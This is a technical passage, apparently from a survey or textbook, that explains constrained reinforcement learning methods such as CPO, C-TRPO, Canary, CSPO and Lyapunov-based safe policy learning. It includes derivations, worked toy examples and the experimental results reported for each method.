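The case for using CPO in practice therefore rests on its experimental results. Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated agents: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower strip. In the Gather task, it earns reward for collecting apples and must avoid bombs. They tested every combination of agent and task except Humanoid-Gather, with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others.

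The baseline was a primal-dual method with the same trust-region policy updates, so the main difference was how each algorithm set λ. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point-mass tasks it then tracked the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, that method stayed close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the agent learned to run. Running made violations much more rewarding, and cost rose sharply before the multiplier adjusted.

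Starting the multiplier λ at 1,000 kept the agent within the limit in the point-mass tasks, but it could reduce the reward substantially because λ could fall only slowly. The baseline's learning rate for λ was 0.01, and costs cannot be negative, so λ could fall by at most 0.01 times the cost limit per update. In Point-Circle, where the limit was 5, falling from 1,000 to zero would have taken at least 20,000 updates. But a high starting value would not have helped in Ant-Circle if λ had already fallen before the agent learned to run.

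"Constrained Policy Optimization" also reports training with fixed penalties. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty of 1 maximised reward and incurred very large costs. Agents trained with a penalty of 5 minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable penalty without a search over fixed values.

Two practical adjustments contributed to these results. One was a stricter cost, which CPO limited in every task but Point-Gather. It added to the original cost a separate network's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within 5 or 20 steps. The learning curves for these tasks show the stricter cost, not the original one. In a separate comparison, the added term generally improved compliance with the original limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but CPO came close to the limit without it.

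The other adjustment was to rely more on the cost critic when estimating cost advantages. For the ant and the humanoid, estimates based on full returns greatly overstated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. The adjustment fixed this, although it introduces bias.

The comparison was fair in that both methods used the same policy update, but the baseline adjusted its multiplier by a simple rule with a constant learning rate, chosen from two values. Stooke and colleagues later developed PID controllers that address the overshoot seen here.

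### A cost barrier inside the trust region

CPO ignores cost until the predicted step would cross the limit. Far from the limit it moves at full speed, and when it arrives, noisy estimates can easily carry it across. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the cost limit into the measure of distance instead. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a penalty to the KL divergence. With unused budget $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ and predicted cost increase $z$, the recommended penalty is

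$$\beta\Big[z+(m-z)\ln\frac{m-z}{m}\Big],$$

and it is infinite when $z>m$. The sum of divergence and penalty must be at most δ, so every policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit. As β shrinks to zero, the update approaches CPO's.

In practice, C-TRPO uses a quadratic approximation, which replaces $H$ with $H+(\beta/m)\,bb^\top$. Inverting this matrix gives the direction $H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$ with

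$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\,G_{RC}}{m+\beta\,G_{CC}}.$$

C-TRPO thus also computes a multiplier for the cost constraint at each update. The multiplier is close to zero when much of the cost budget remains and rises smoothly to $G_{RC}/G_{CC}$ as the budget runs out. CPO's multiplier has this same value when the policy is exactly at the limit.

In the two-action example, starting from $p=0.2$ with δ = 0.05 and β = 1, the C-TRPO step leads to $p\approx0.290$, compared with 0.318 for CPO. The C-TRPO line search, which checks the full penalty, reduces this to about 0.270 if it multiplies the step by 0.8. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and very small steps, the policy never leaves the feasible set and converges to an optimal feasible policy, if the parameters can represent every policy.

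If the policy leaves the feasible set, C-TRPO minimises cost as CPO does, but continues until the cost is below a stricter threshold, which is 80% of the limit in the experiments. This prevents the policy from hovering at the boundary.

They compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, with 5 seeds each. They measured safety during training by adding up the cost above the limit over all updates, without letting updates below the limit offset those above it. C-TRPO had a lower total than CPO on six of the eight tasks. On the ant task its total was 244, compared with 1,324 for CPO, with almost the same reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it was 105, compared with 1,142. On the humanoid task and one car task, C-TRPO's total was slightly higher. The idealised algorithm has zero violations, but C-TRPO's totals were far from zero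 because the barrier depends on noisy cost estimates. In an ablation, C-TRPO without the stricter recovery threshold still had a lower total than CPO with it, so most of the gain came from the barrier.

### Limiting the probability of a costly run

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts CPO to limit the probability that a run's total cost $C$ exceeds $d$, instead of the average cost. This becomes an ordinary cost limit if each run that exceeds $d$ is assigned a cost of 1 and every other run a cost of 0, but if violations are rare, few runs contain any information about it. For example, a policy at a 2% limit exceeds $d$ in about 20 of 1,000 runs.

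Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation using only the mean $J_C$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. The probability of exceeding $d$ is at most ε if $J_C\le d$ and

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-J_C)^2.$$

Every run with a non-zero cost helps to estimate these two quantities. For ε = 0.02, the condition requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The condition is very conservative in the two-action example, where a run exceeds $d=0.3$ whenever the agent chooses "fast". The 2% target allows the agent to choose "fast" with probability up to $p=0.02$. A limit of 0.3 on the average cost of the worst 2% of runs lowers this maximum to 0.006, and Cantelli's condition lowers it to 0.0018.

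To handle the variance, Tangri and Calliess add the accumulated cost to the state, as Chow and colleagues did, which turns $C^2$ into a sum over time. CPO's surrogate and worst-case bound then apply. When an update is infeasible but the trust region contains a policy whose predicted mean cost is within the limit, Canary reduces the violation of Cantelli's condition while respecting the mean limit. If there is no such policy, it reduces the mean first.

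Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with a 2% target and 30 seeds on three tasks: an ant with a limited battery, navigation around hazards, and a small icy grid. They counted a seed as safe if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%. The comparison methods included CPO with 0/1 costs and CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method that limits the average cost of the worst runs.

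| Task | Canary: safe seeds, reward | CVaR-CPO: safe seeds, reward | CPO: safe seeds, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with battery | 100%, 81 | 0%, 123 | 0%, 203 |
| Navigation | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 6.4 | 0%, 12.1 |
| Icy grid | 87%, 0.67 | 53%, 0.93 | 7%, 0.96 |

Canary was the most reliable overall, but on the navigation task CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and earned more reward. CPO often came close to the target, with average violation probabilities of 3% to 6%, and earned considerably more reward on the first two tasks.

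On the ant and navigation tasks, Canary settled on a policy that violated its own constraint, Cantelli's condition, with every seed. Most of these policies still met the 2% target because the condition is much stricter than the target. The worst-case bound doesn't explain this success either, since the experiments used undiscounted costs, for which the bound is infinite.

### Correcting a learned multiplier

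Trust-region updates need conjugate gradients and a line search, and simpler methods often perform as well. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to a learned multiplier and PPO-style updates but borrow the idea of computing part of the price from the current gradients. While cost is above the limit, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda+\kappa\,\frac{(J_C-d)^+}{\|b\|^2},$$

with κ between 0 and 1. By itself, the second term corresponds to the shortest parameter step that would remove a fraction κ of the excess, if cost were linear. It resembles the term $\Delta_k/(\alpha G_{CC})$ in CPO's multiplier but measures length in the parameters themselves instead of through the Fisher matrix. It is also a proportional control term, like that of Stooke and colleagues, whose strength adapts to the slope of the cost. Where cost changes steeply with θ the added price is small, which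 avoids overshooting.

The correction is zero when cost is at or below the limit, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. In the two-action example, it damps only the half of each cycle in which cost is too high, but the cycles still shrink. With κ = 0.3 and equal, very small steps for θ and λ, each small cycle is about 4% of the size of the one before. Belouadah and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate stationary point, but they give no bound like CPO's on the excess cost of each new policy.

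The tests of CSPO covered nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 5 seeds. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the highest reward of any method that met the limit. CPO and C-TRPO each exceeded the limit on several of these tasks, with final costs of 33 and 35 on the task that was hardest for them. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at about the same cost. CSPO also needed κ = 0.85 for locomotion tasks but 0.3 for navigation tasks. As its design implies, it returned to the cost limit more slowly where the cost gradient was large. On the ant task, this took an average of 5.3 training epochs in the steepest regions and 3.6 in the flattest.

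## Turning a cost limit into a Lyapunov condition at each state

CPO checks a prediction of each new policy's total expected cost. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this check with a separate one-step condition in every state. If the values are exact, any policy that meets all of these conditions has an expected cost within the limit, however much it differs from the old policy, so the method needs no trust region.

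### From one-step conditions to the overall limit

In control theory, a Lyapunov function measures a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system continually loses. Here the quantity is an allowance for future cost: $L(s)$ is the expected cost that the agent may still incur from state $s$ onwards. For a policy $\pi$, define the Bellman operator

$$T_\pi[L](s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big],$$

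which adds the cost of one step to the expected allowance at the next state. Suppose that every episode starts in state $s_0$. The method requires a function $L\ge0$ with

$$L(s_0)\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_\pi[L](s)\le L(s)\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

The second condition means that the allowance in each state covers the next step's cost and the allowance that the agent needs afterwards.

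To prove that such a policy is feasible, apply the operator repeatedly. If one function is at least as large as another in every state, it remains so after applying $T_\pi$ to both. So $T_\pi[L]\le L$ implies $T_\pi^2[L]\le T_\pi[L]\le L$, and after $n$ applications

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n L(s_n)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\le L(s).$$

Since $L$ is never negative, the expected cost of the first $n$ steps is at most $L(s)$. This holds for every $n$, so $V_C^\pi(s)\le L(s)$. At the starting state, $J_C(\pi)\le L(s_0)\le d$.

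The proof does not compare the new policy with an old one or use the new policy's visitation distribution. The difficulty is finding a suitable $L$. Chow and colleagues say that earlier reinforcement learning work designed Lyapunov functions by hand. They construct theirs from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is already feasible.

### Adding a budget to the baseline's cost

The baseline's own expected future cost, $V_C^{\pi_B}$, can serve as the Lyapunov function because it satisfies the inequality with equality for the baseline and its value at the start is $J_C(\pi_B)\le d$. But it leaves little room for improvement, since a new policy must then satisfy $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\le0$ in every state. In the two-action example, with "always slow" as the baseline, this condition forbids "fast" altogether, although the cost limit allows it 30% of the time.

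The remedy is to add an auxiliary cost budget $\epsilon(s)\ge0$ to the cost in each state:

$$L_\epsilon(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The baseline now meets the inequality with $\epsilon(s)$ to spare in each state. With $Q_L(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L_\epsilon(s')$, the condition on a new policy becomes

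$$\sum_a\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_L(s,a)\le\epsilon(s).$$

In each state, the policy may therefore raise expected cost, as measured by $Q_L$, by at most $\epsilon(s)$. The condition at the start limits the budgets themselves. Since $L_\epsilon(s_0)=J_C(\pi_B)+\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)\epsilon(s)$, it requires

$$\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)\,\epsilon(s)\le d-J_C(\pi_B).$$

The right-hand side is the baseline's slack. In the two-action example, the slack is 0.3 and there is only one state, so the condition becomes $p\le0.3$ and a single update reaches the optimum. With many states, the method has to divide the slack among them.

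### When the right budget exists

Lemma 1 of the 2018 paper shows that some budget is exactly right for an optimal policy $\pi^*$. If negative budgets are allowed, there is an $\epsilon$ for which $L_\epsilon$ equals $V_C^{\pi^*}$ in every state:

$$\epsilon(s)=\sum_a\big[\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_C^{\pi^*}(s,a).$$

We can check this by subtracting the baseline's one-step cost and expected next $V_C^{\pi^*}$ from $V_C^{\pi^*}(s)$, which leaves this sum. The formula in the paper's proof has the opposite sign, but the rest of the argument uses only the size of $\epsilon$. Computing this budget requires knowing $\pi^*$, which the algorithm is meant to find.

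Chow and colleagues therefore consider an upper bound on its size. In the discounted form that Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, give, with costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$ per step, the bound is

$$\epsilon^*(s)=\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\big|\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big|.$$

Theorem 1 states that the policies allowed by $L_{\epsilon^*}$ include an optimal one, provided that the baseline is close enough to optimal. The required closeness is Assumption 1:

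$$\max_s\epsilon^*(s)\le\min\Big\{(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi_B)\big),\;\;c_{\max}\,\frac{c_{\max}-(1-\gamma)\bar D}{c_{\max}+(1-\gamma)\bar D}\Big\},$$

where $\bar D$ is the highest expected cost of any policy from any state. The first term keeps $L_{\epsilon^*}(s_0)$ within $d$, and the second ensures that $\pi^*$ satisfies the inequality in every state. Under the same assumption, Theorem 2 shows that ordinary dynamic programming, restricted in each state to the action probabilities that $L_{\epsilon^*}$ allows, solves the constrained problem. Chow and colleagues describe this as the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle of optimality.

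The assumption is hard to check because it depends on the distance to an unknown policy. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) acknowledges this difficulty, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper listed it as a main reservation.

Assumption 1 is also restrictive. If the limit binds, so that $J_C(\pi^*)=d$, the assumption holds only when the baseline is already the optimal policy. By Lemma 1, the baseline's slack then equals $\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)\epsilon(s)$. Because $Q_C^{\pi^*}$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the exact budget $\epsilon(s)$ is at most half of $\epsilon^*(s)$. Since $\rho^{\pi_B}$ sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the slack is at most $\max_s\epsilon^*(s)/(2(1-\gamma))$. Under Assumption 1, this bound is at most half the slack, so the slack must be zero. Then $\epsilon^*$ must also be zero, which means that $\pi_B=\pi^*$.

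In the two-action example, a baseline of $p=0.2$ has a slack of 0.1, but $\epsilon^*$ is $0.1+0.1=0.2$, twice the slack. If the limit does not bind, an optimal policy has cost below $d$, and because the best reward is a concave function of the limit, removing the limit would not increase it. Theorem 1 thus covers only baselines that are already optimal and problems in which the limit does not affect the best reward. The feasibility proof still holds because it applies to any $L$ that meets the conditions.

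### A linear program for the budget

In their algorithms, Chow and colleagues replace $\epsilon^*$ with the largest budget that the slack allows. They measure its size by adding up the budgets of all states, which gives a linear program:

$$\max_{\epsilon\ge0}\;\sum_s\epsilon(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)\,\epsilon(s)\le d-J_C(\pi_B).$$

One unit of budget in state $s$ uses up $\rho^{\pi_B}(s)$ units of slack, so budget is cheapest in the state that the baseline visits least. The solution puts everything there. If $\underline{s}$ is the least-visited state, then

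$$\epsilon(\underline{s})=\frac{d-J_C(\pi_B)}{\rho^{\pi_B}(\underline{s})},$$

and the budget is zero elsewhere.

The second solution comes from requiring the same budget in every state. The largest constant budget is

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_C(\pi_B)\big).$$

Without a discount, the budget is the slack divided by the baseline's expected number of steps. An upper bound on the number of steps also works but gives a smaller budget.

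Chow and colleagues maximise the total because, they argue, a larger budget allows more policies, so an optimal one is more likely to be among them. This is not always true, because a budget in one state raises $L$ there and makes every action that leads to that state look more costly. Suppose the baseline enters a side room in 10% of episodes and otherwise stops at once. In the room, the agent can take a risk that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, but the baseline never does. There is no other reward and no discount, and the cost limit is 1, so the best policy always enters and takes the risk.

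The room is the least-visited state, so the linear program gives it a budget of $1/0.1=10$. The agent may now take the risk whenever it is in the room. But $L$ is 10 in the room and 0 after stopping, and the starting state has no budget, so the agent can enter the room at most 10% of the time. Later updates produce the same restriction, so expected reward stays at 0.1 and nine-tenths of the limit goes unused. With an even split of the budget, the agent can enter more often after each update, and its reward approaches 1.

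### Safe policy iteration

Safe policy iteration (SPI) uses the current policy as the baseline for the next one. Starting from a feasible policy $\pi_0$, it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the expected cost of the current policy $\pi_k$, divide its slack into budgets, and form $L_\epsilon$.
2. Compute the current policy's reward values $Q_R^{\pi_k}$.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ while satisfying the Lyapunov inequality.

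The third step solves a small linear program in each state. Each program has one cost constraint, so at least one optimal solution mixes no more than two actions. The programs involve no trade-off between states because the budgets have already fixed how much extra cost each state may add.

Every new policy is feasible by the argument above, and reward never falls from one policy to the next. The current policy satisfies all the inequalities, so the new one does at least as well in every state when measured by $Q_R^{\pi_k}$. Applying the reward version of the Bellman operator repeatedly then gives $V_R^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)\ge V_R^{\pi_k}(s)$ in every state. To prove that the policies also converge, Chow and colleagues add small regularising terms to the budget program and the policy update. They suggest entropy as one choice for these terms, which mainly break ties. They state that the algorithm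 is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

In each iteration, safe value iteration (SVI) applies one Bellman update to the reward values instead of fully evaluating the policy, then rebuilds $L_\epsilon$ around the resulting policy. SVI is guaranteed to remain feasible and converge, but not to improve reward steadily.

Both algorithms need a feasible starting policy. Mhamed and Gu (2023) argue in *SCPO* that this requirement limits the approach because a feasible policy can be hard to find. When the model is known, an ordinary MDP algorithm can find the policy with the lowest cost, which is feasible if any policy is. In an unknown environment, the agent must first learn a feasible policy, and it may exceed the cost limit while learning.

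### A two-step example

Even with a known model and exact values, safe policy iteration can stop at a policy whose return is well below the optimum. For example, in a two-step episode without discounting, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action, which has no reward or cost, and a risky action, which has a cost of 1. The risky action's reward is 1 at the first step and 3 at the second. The limit on expected cost is 1.

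Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of taking the risk at the two steps. The problem is to maximise $q_1+3q_2$ subject to $q_1+q_2\le1$. The best policy takes the risk only at the second step and earns 3.

The baseline takes no risks, so its slack is 1. An even split gives each step a budget of 0.5. The allowance $L$ is then 0.5 at the second step and 1 at the first, and the Lyapunov inequalities are

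$$q_2\le0.5,\qquad q_1+0.5\le1.$$

Taking either risk adds reward, so the update sets both probabilities to 0.5, and the policy's reward is $0.5+1.5=2$. Its expected cost is 1, which leaves no slack, so all budgets are zero at the next update. $L$ is then the policy's own expected cost, and the two inequalities are the same as before, so the algorithm stays at a reward of 2.

The agent could get more reward by reducing the risk at the first step and increasing it at the second by the same amount. The state-wise conditions forbid this, because lowering the cost at the first step does not loosen the limit at the second during the same update. The agent also has no reason to lower the cost at the first step alone, since that would only reduce its reward.

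Other divisions of the initial slack lead to other stopping points:

| Budget at steps 1 and 2 | Probability of risk at steps 1 and 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 3 |

The last row is the budget that Lemma 1 gives for the optimal policy. The linear program cannot identify it because the agent visits each step exactly once, so every division of the budget has the same total. The objective does not depend on where risk earns the most reward. An entropy term would break the tie in favour of the even split, which would lead to a reward of about 2.

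A Lagrange multiplier handles this example easily because it penalizes cost at the same rate at both steps. At any rate between 1 and 3, the risk is worth taking only at the second step. By contrast, in the two-action example, the Lyapunov method reaches the optimum in one update, and no fixed multiplier reaches it.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid dividing the slack. Their algorithm learns an estimate of the cost the agent has incurred on its way to each state, and requires that cost plus the expected future cost to be at most $d$. The guarantee requires successive policies to be close to each other, but not to the optimum. In the two-step example, though, small equal updates raise both risks until each reaches 0.5, so this method also stops at a reward of 2. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions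 are generally stricter than the original limit and that the final policy may be suboptimal.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), like *Sauté RL*, instead makes the remaining budget part of the state. If the agent has budget $b_t$ and incurs cost $c_t$, its next budget is $(b_t-c_t)/\gamma$. In the example, an agent that takes the first risk reaches the second step with a budget of 0 and must be safe, while one that waits arrives with a budget of 1 and can earn 3. Waiting therefore has the higher value under ordinary value estimates. This exact accounting suits deterministic problems. For random environments, *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses a softer rule that keeps the expected cost from each state and budget pair within that budget. The disadvantage is a larger state space.

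### Grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts near one corner and must reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. The agent can pass through the obstacles that fill a fraction of the grid, but each time step on an obstacle has a cost of 1. The standard limit on expected cost is 5. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

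In the first set of experiments, Chow and colleagues gave the algorithms the transition probabilities and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Every method started from the policy with the lowest cost. Two of the comparison methods replace the limit with a stricter one that is easier to enforce. The step-wise method divides the limit equally over the maximum number of steps, which allows an expected cost of only $5/200=0.025$ per step. The super-martingale method uses an estimate of future cost that never falls below $d$ before the episode ends, so any further cost brings the total above the limit. The team ran each of these two methods with both value iteration and policy iteration, and also tested a Lagrangian method and the exact linear program over state-action visits.

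All four versions of the stricter methods stayed within the limit but earned little more than the starting policy. Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and earned a high reward at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also always stayed within the limit and was close to optimal when there were few obstacles, but its reward fell as their number grew. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimal reward in most settings but began to exceed the limit at higher densities. Chow and colleagues attribute both safe value iteration's falling reward and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems.

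The exact linear program finds the optimum, so the argument for the Lyapunov algorithms in this setting is that they are faster. On a larger 60 by 60 grid, the linear program took more than 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (60 policy updates at about 25 seconds each), and safe value iteration took about 5,000 seconds (200 updates). One reviewer still thought the Lyapunov algorithms needed a great deal of computation for a grid world.

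Another reviewer objected to the theory behind these tests. The 2018 paper uses undiscounted costs and assumes that every stationary policy ends the episode within a fixed number of steps. The reviewer pointed out that this assumption rules out visiting any state twice, whereas an agent on the grid can walk in circles. Discounting the costs makes the assumption unnecessary. The feasibility proof works without it because it only requires $L$ to be finite and non-negative, but the convergence results in the 2018 paper rely on it.

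In the second set of experiments, the agent did not know the transition probabilities. Neural networks estimated the values, and a policy network learned to imitate the solutions of the state-by-state linear programs, with the same budget in every state. The agent saw either its position or an image of the whole grid, and the cost limit was 1 or 5. These runs started from a random policy, which might not be feasible, so the guarantee did not apply at first. Once either Lyapunov algorithm had found a feasible policy, its later policies stayed within the limit, and in some cases they earned about as much reward as algorithms with no limit.

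The Lagrangian versions often earned less reward and broke the cost limit more often during training. In one setting, with a limit of 5 and the agent's position as input, they did not always stay within the limit. They used a fixed multiplier chosen by grid search, but Chow and colleagues report that a multiplier learned by gradient ascent performed similarly or worse.

Satija and colleagues later compared the Lyapunov method with their own on a 12 by 12 grid, using 20 random seeds. Each pit added 10 to the cost and the limit was 20, so the agent could cross two pits on average. Both methods used neural networks and started from random policies. The Lyapunov method earned more reward but was worse at staying within the limit, and both methods exceeded it early in training.

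## Policy gradient updates under Lyapunov conditions

Safe policy iteration solves a small linear program in every state, which is practical only if the agent chooses from a short list of actions. A robot that sets its wheel speeds has a continuous range of actions. It also has infinitely many possible states, each with its own Lyapunov condition. In 2019, Chow and colleagues adapted the method to such problems by replacing the linear programs with policy gradient updates. With the previous policy as the baseline $\pi_B$, each update should solve

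$$\max_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int\big[\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_L(s,a)\,da\le\epsilon(s)\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

Two approximate solutions have been proposed. Parameter projection adjusts the step in θ so that the Lyapunov conditions hold on average over the recorded states. Action projection uses an ordinary policy gradient algorithm to update θ, then corrects any action that would break the condition in the current state.

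Both work with PPO and with DDPG. A DDPG policy outputs a single action $\pi_\theta(s)$ in each state, so it has no score function, and its gradient comes from the chain rule:

$$\nabla J_R=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_aQ_R^\pi(s,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}.$$

DDPG estimates this gradient from stored data that earlier policies collected. It can therefore learn from less new experience than CPO, which needs fresh data for every update. However, the stored states no longer follow the current policy's visitation distribution.

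### Parameter projection

Let $u=\theta-\theta_B$ be the step away from the baseline's parameters. For a small step, the left side of the condition in state $s$ is approximately $b_s^\top u$, where

$$b_s=\int\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_L(s,a)\,da.$$

This has the same form as one state's contribution in the policy gradient theorem. Chow and colleagues also linearise the reward and penalise the KL divergence from the baseline with weight β. In the notation used for CPO, the problem becomes

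$$\max_u\;g^\top u-\frac{\beta}{2}u^\top Hu\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_s^\top u\le\epsilon(s)\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

There are still infinitely many conditions. A program could limit the largest violation over all states, but the maximum is not differentiable everywhere, which can make training unstable. Chow and colleagues instead average both sides of the conditions over the states that the baseline visited.

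If every state has the same budget, $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d-J_C(\pi_B))$, the averaged condition is the CPO constraint. A constant budget raises the Lyapunov function equally everywhere, to $L=V_C^{\pi_B}+\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So $Q_L$ differs from $Q_C^{\pi_B}$ only by a constant, which drops out of $b_s$ as a baseline does. Averaging with the normalised weights $(1-\gamma)\rho^{\pi_B}(s)$ gives

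$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)\,b_s^\top u\le(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi_B)\big).$$

By the policy gradient theorem for costs, $\sum_s\rho^{\pi_B}(s)b_s=\nabla J_C=b$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ leaves

$$J_C(\pi_B)+b^\top u\le d,$$

which is CPO's linearised cost limit. The resulting step is $u=\frac1\beta H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$, and its multiplier is CPO's with $1/\beta$ in place of the step size α. The differences that remain are the KL penalty, which replaces a fixed trust region, and the missing line search. With an uneven budget, the averaged gradient is that of cost plus budget, and the two constraints no longer match.

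Averaging also changes which policies an update can reach. In the earlier two-step example, safe policy iteration with an even budget stopped at risk probabilities of $q_1=q_2=0.5$ and a reward of 2. The averaged condition only requires that $q_1+q_2$ not rise. If each probability has its own parameter, the multiplier is 2 and the step points along $(-1,1)$, which lowers the first risk and raises the second. These changes cancel, so expected cost stays at 1 while the reward approaches 3, the optimum.

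But each of these updates breaks the Lyapunov condition at the second step of the episode, so the feasibility proof no longer applies. The policy stays within the limit here because the agent visits both steps whatever it does. When a policy change affects where the agent goes, the averaged condition can allow a policy that far exceeds the limit. In the earlier side-room example, with the cost limit lowered to 0.1, the baseline enters the room in 10% of episodes and never takes the risk. Taking the risk has a cost of 1. Even before linearisation, the averaged condition limits only the risk inside the room, weighted by the baseline's 10% of visits. A policy that always enters and always takes the risk therefore satisfies the condition, although its expected cost is 1, ten times the limit.

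With the same even budget, the separate conditions allow the agent to take the risk at most 9.1% of the time when it is in the room. The agent can then enter the room in every episode at an expected cost of only 0.091. Parameter projection therefore has to take small steps, for the same reason CPO does.

### Action projection

Action projection has a separate condition for each state and checks it only when the agent visits that state. The policy network proposes an action $a_\theta(s)$, and a final layer moves it to the nearest action that satisfies the condition. Dalal and colleagues introduced such a safety layer in 2018 for limits on a single step. With a Lyapunov function, the same kind of layer can enforce a limit on cumulative cost.

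Let $a_B$ be the baseline's action and let $h=\nabla_aQ_L(s,a)$, evaluated at $a_B$. With a constant budget, $h$ is the gradient of the ordinary cost critic. Linearising $Q_L$ around the baseline's action gives the problem

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-a_\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h^\top(a-a_B)\le\epsilon.$$

If the proposal already meets the condition, it stays as it is. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary. Attaching a multiplier ν to the condition and setting the derivative to zero gives $a=a_\theta-\nu h$. Substituting this into $h^\top(a-a_B)=\epsilon$ determines ν, so in both cases

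$$a=a_\theta-\nu h,\qquad\nu=\left[\frac{h^\top(a_\theta-a_B)-\epsilon}{\|h\|^2}\right]^+.$$

The multiplier is specific to the state, and the agent computes it afresh for each action.

Proposition 1 of the 2019 preprint has a plus sign before the correction term, which would move the action the wrong way and double the excess over the budget. Chow, Nachum and colleagues changed it to a minus in the version published in 2020, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, and added a mixing weight η between 0 and 1. The layer first mixes the proposed action with the baseline action, giving $(1-\eta)a_\theta+\eta a_B$, and then projects the result.

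Suppose a robot chooses a speed $a$ once, with both reward and cost equal to $a$ and a cost limit of 0.3. The baseline speed is 0.2, so the budget is 0.1 and $h=1$. A proposed speed of 0.8 gives $\nu=0.6-0.1=0.5$, so the corrected speed is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, which is at the limit. The formula with the plus sign would give 1.3.

If cost is $a^2$ instead, the linear approximation can let the layer accept actions that exceed the budget. At the baseline, the cost is 0.04, the budget is 0.26 and $h=0.4$. The linearised condition permits any speed up to 0.85, where the true cost is 0.72. The new action must therefore stay close to the baseline's, a restriction the exact Lyapunov condition doesn't need.

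The closed form covers a single cost limit, or several if at most one is active at a time. Otherwise, the network can include a numerical solver for the quadratic problem. For stochastic policies, the published experiments used Gaussian distributions with a learned mean and a fixed variance. Chow and colleagues left learned variance to future work.

### How gradients pass through the layer

Because the correction is a formula, a program can differentiate through it and train the network and the layer together. Where the layer does nothing, its output changes one for one with the proposal. Where it is active, the derivative of the output with respect to the proposal is

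$$I-\frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}.$$

This matrix removes the component along $h$ and leaves the rest. If $h=(1,0)$ and the gradient of the reward critic is $(2,1)$, the network receives $(0,1)$. The policy can then improve along the boundary of the allowed region but gets no signal to push further across it. CPO similarly removes the cost component from its parameter step, but only once for all states together. With a one-dimensional action, as in the speed example, an active layer blocks the whole gradient from that state.

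The preprint's pseudocode instead takes an ordinary policy gradient step and applies the projection afterwards. This is valid if the critic estimates the value of proposing an action, with the correction treated as part of the environment. If the critic estimates the value of the action the agent actually takes, the update also needs the derivative above.

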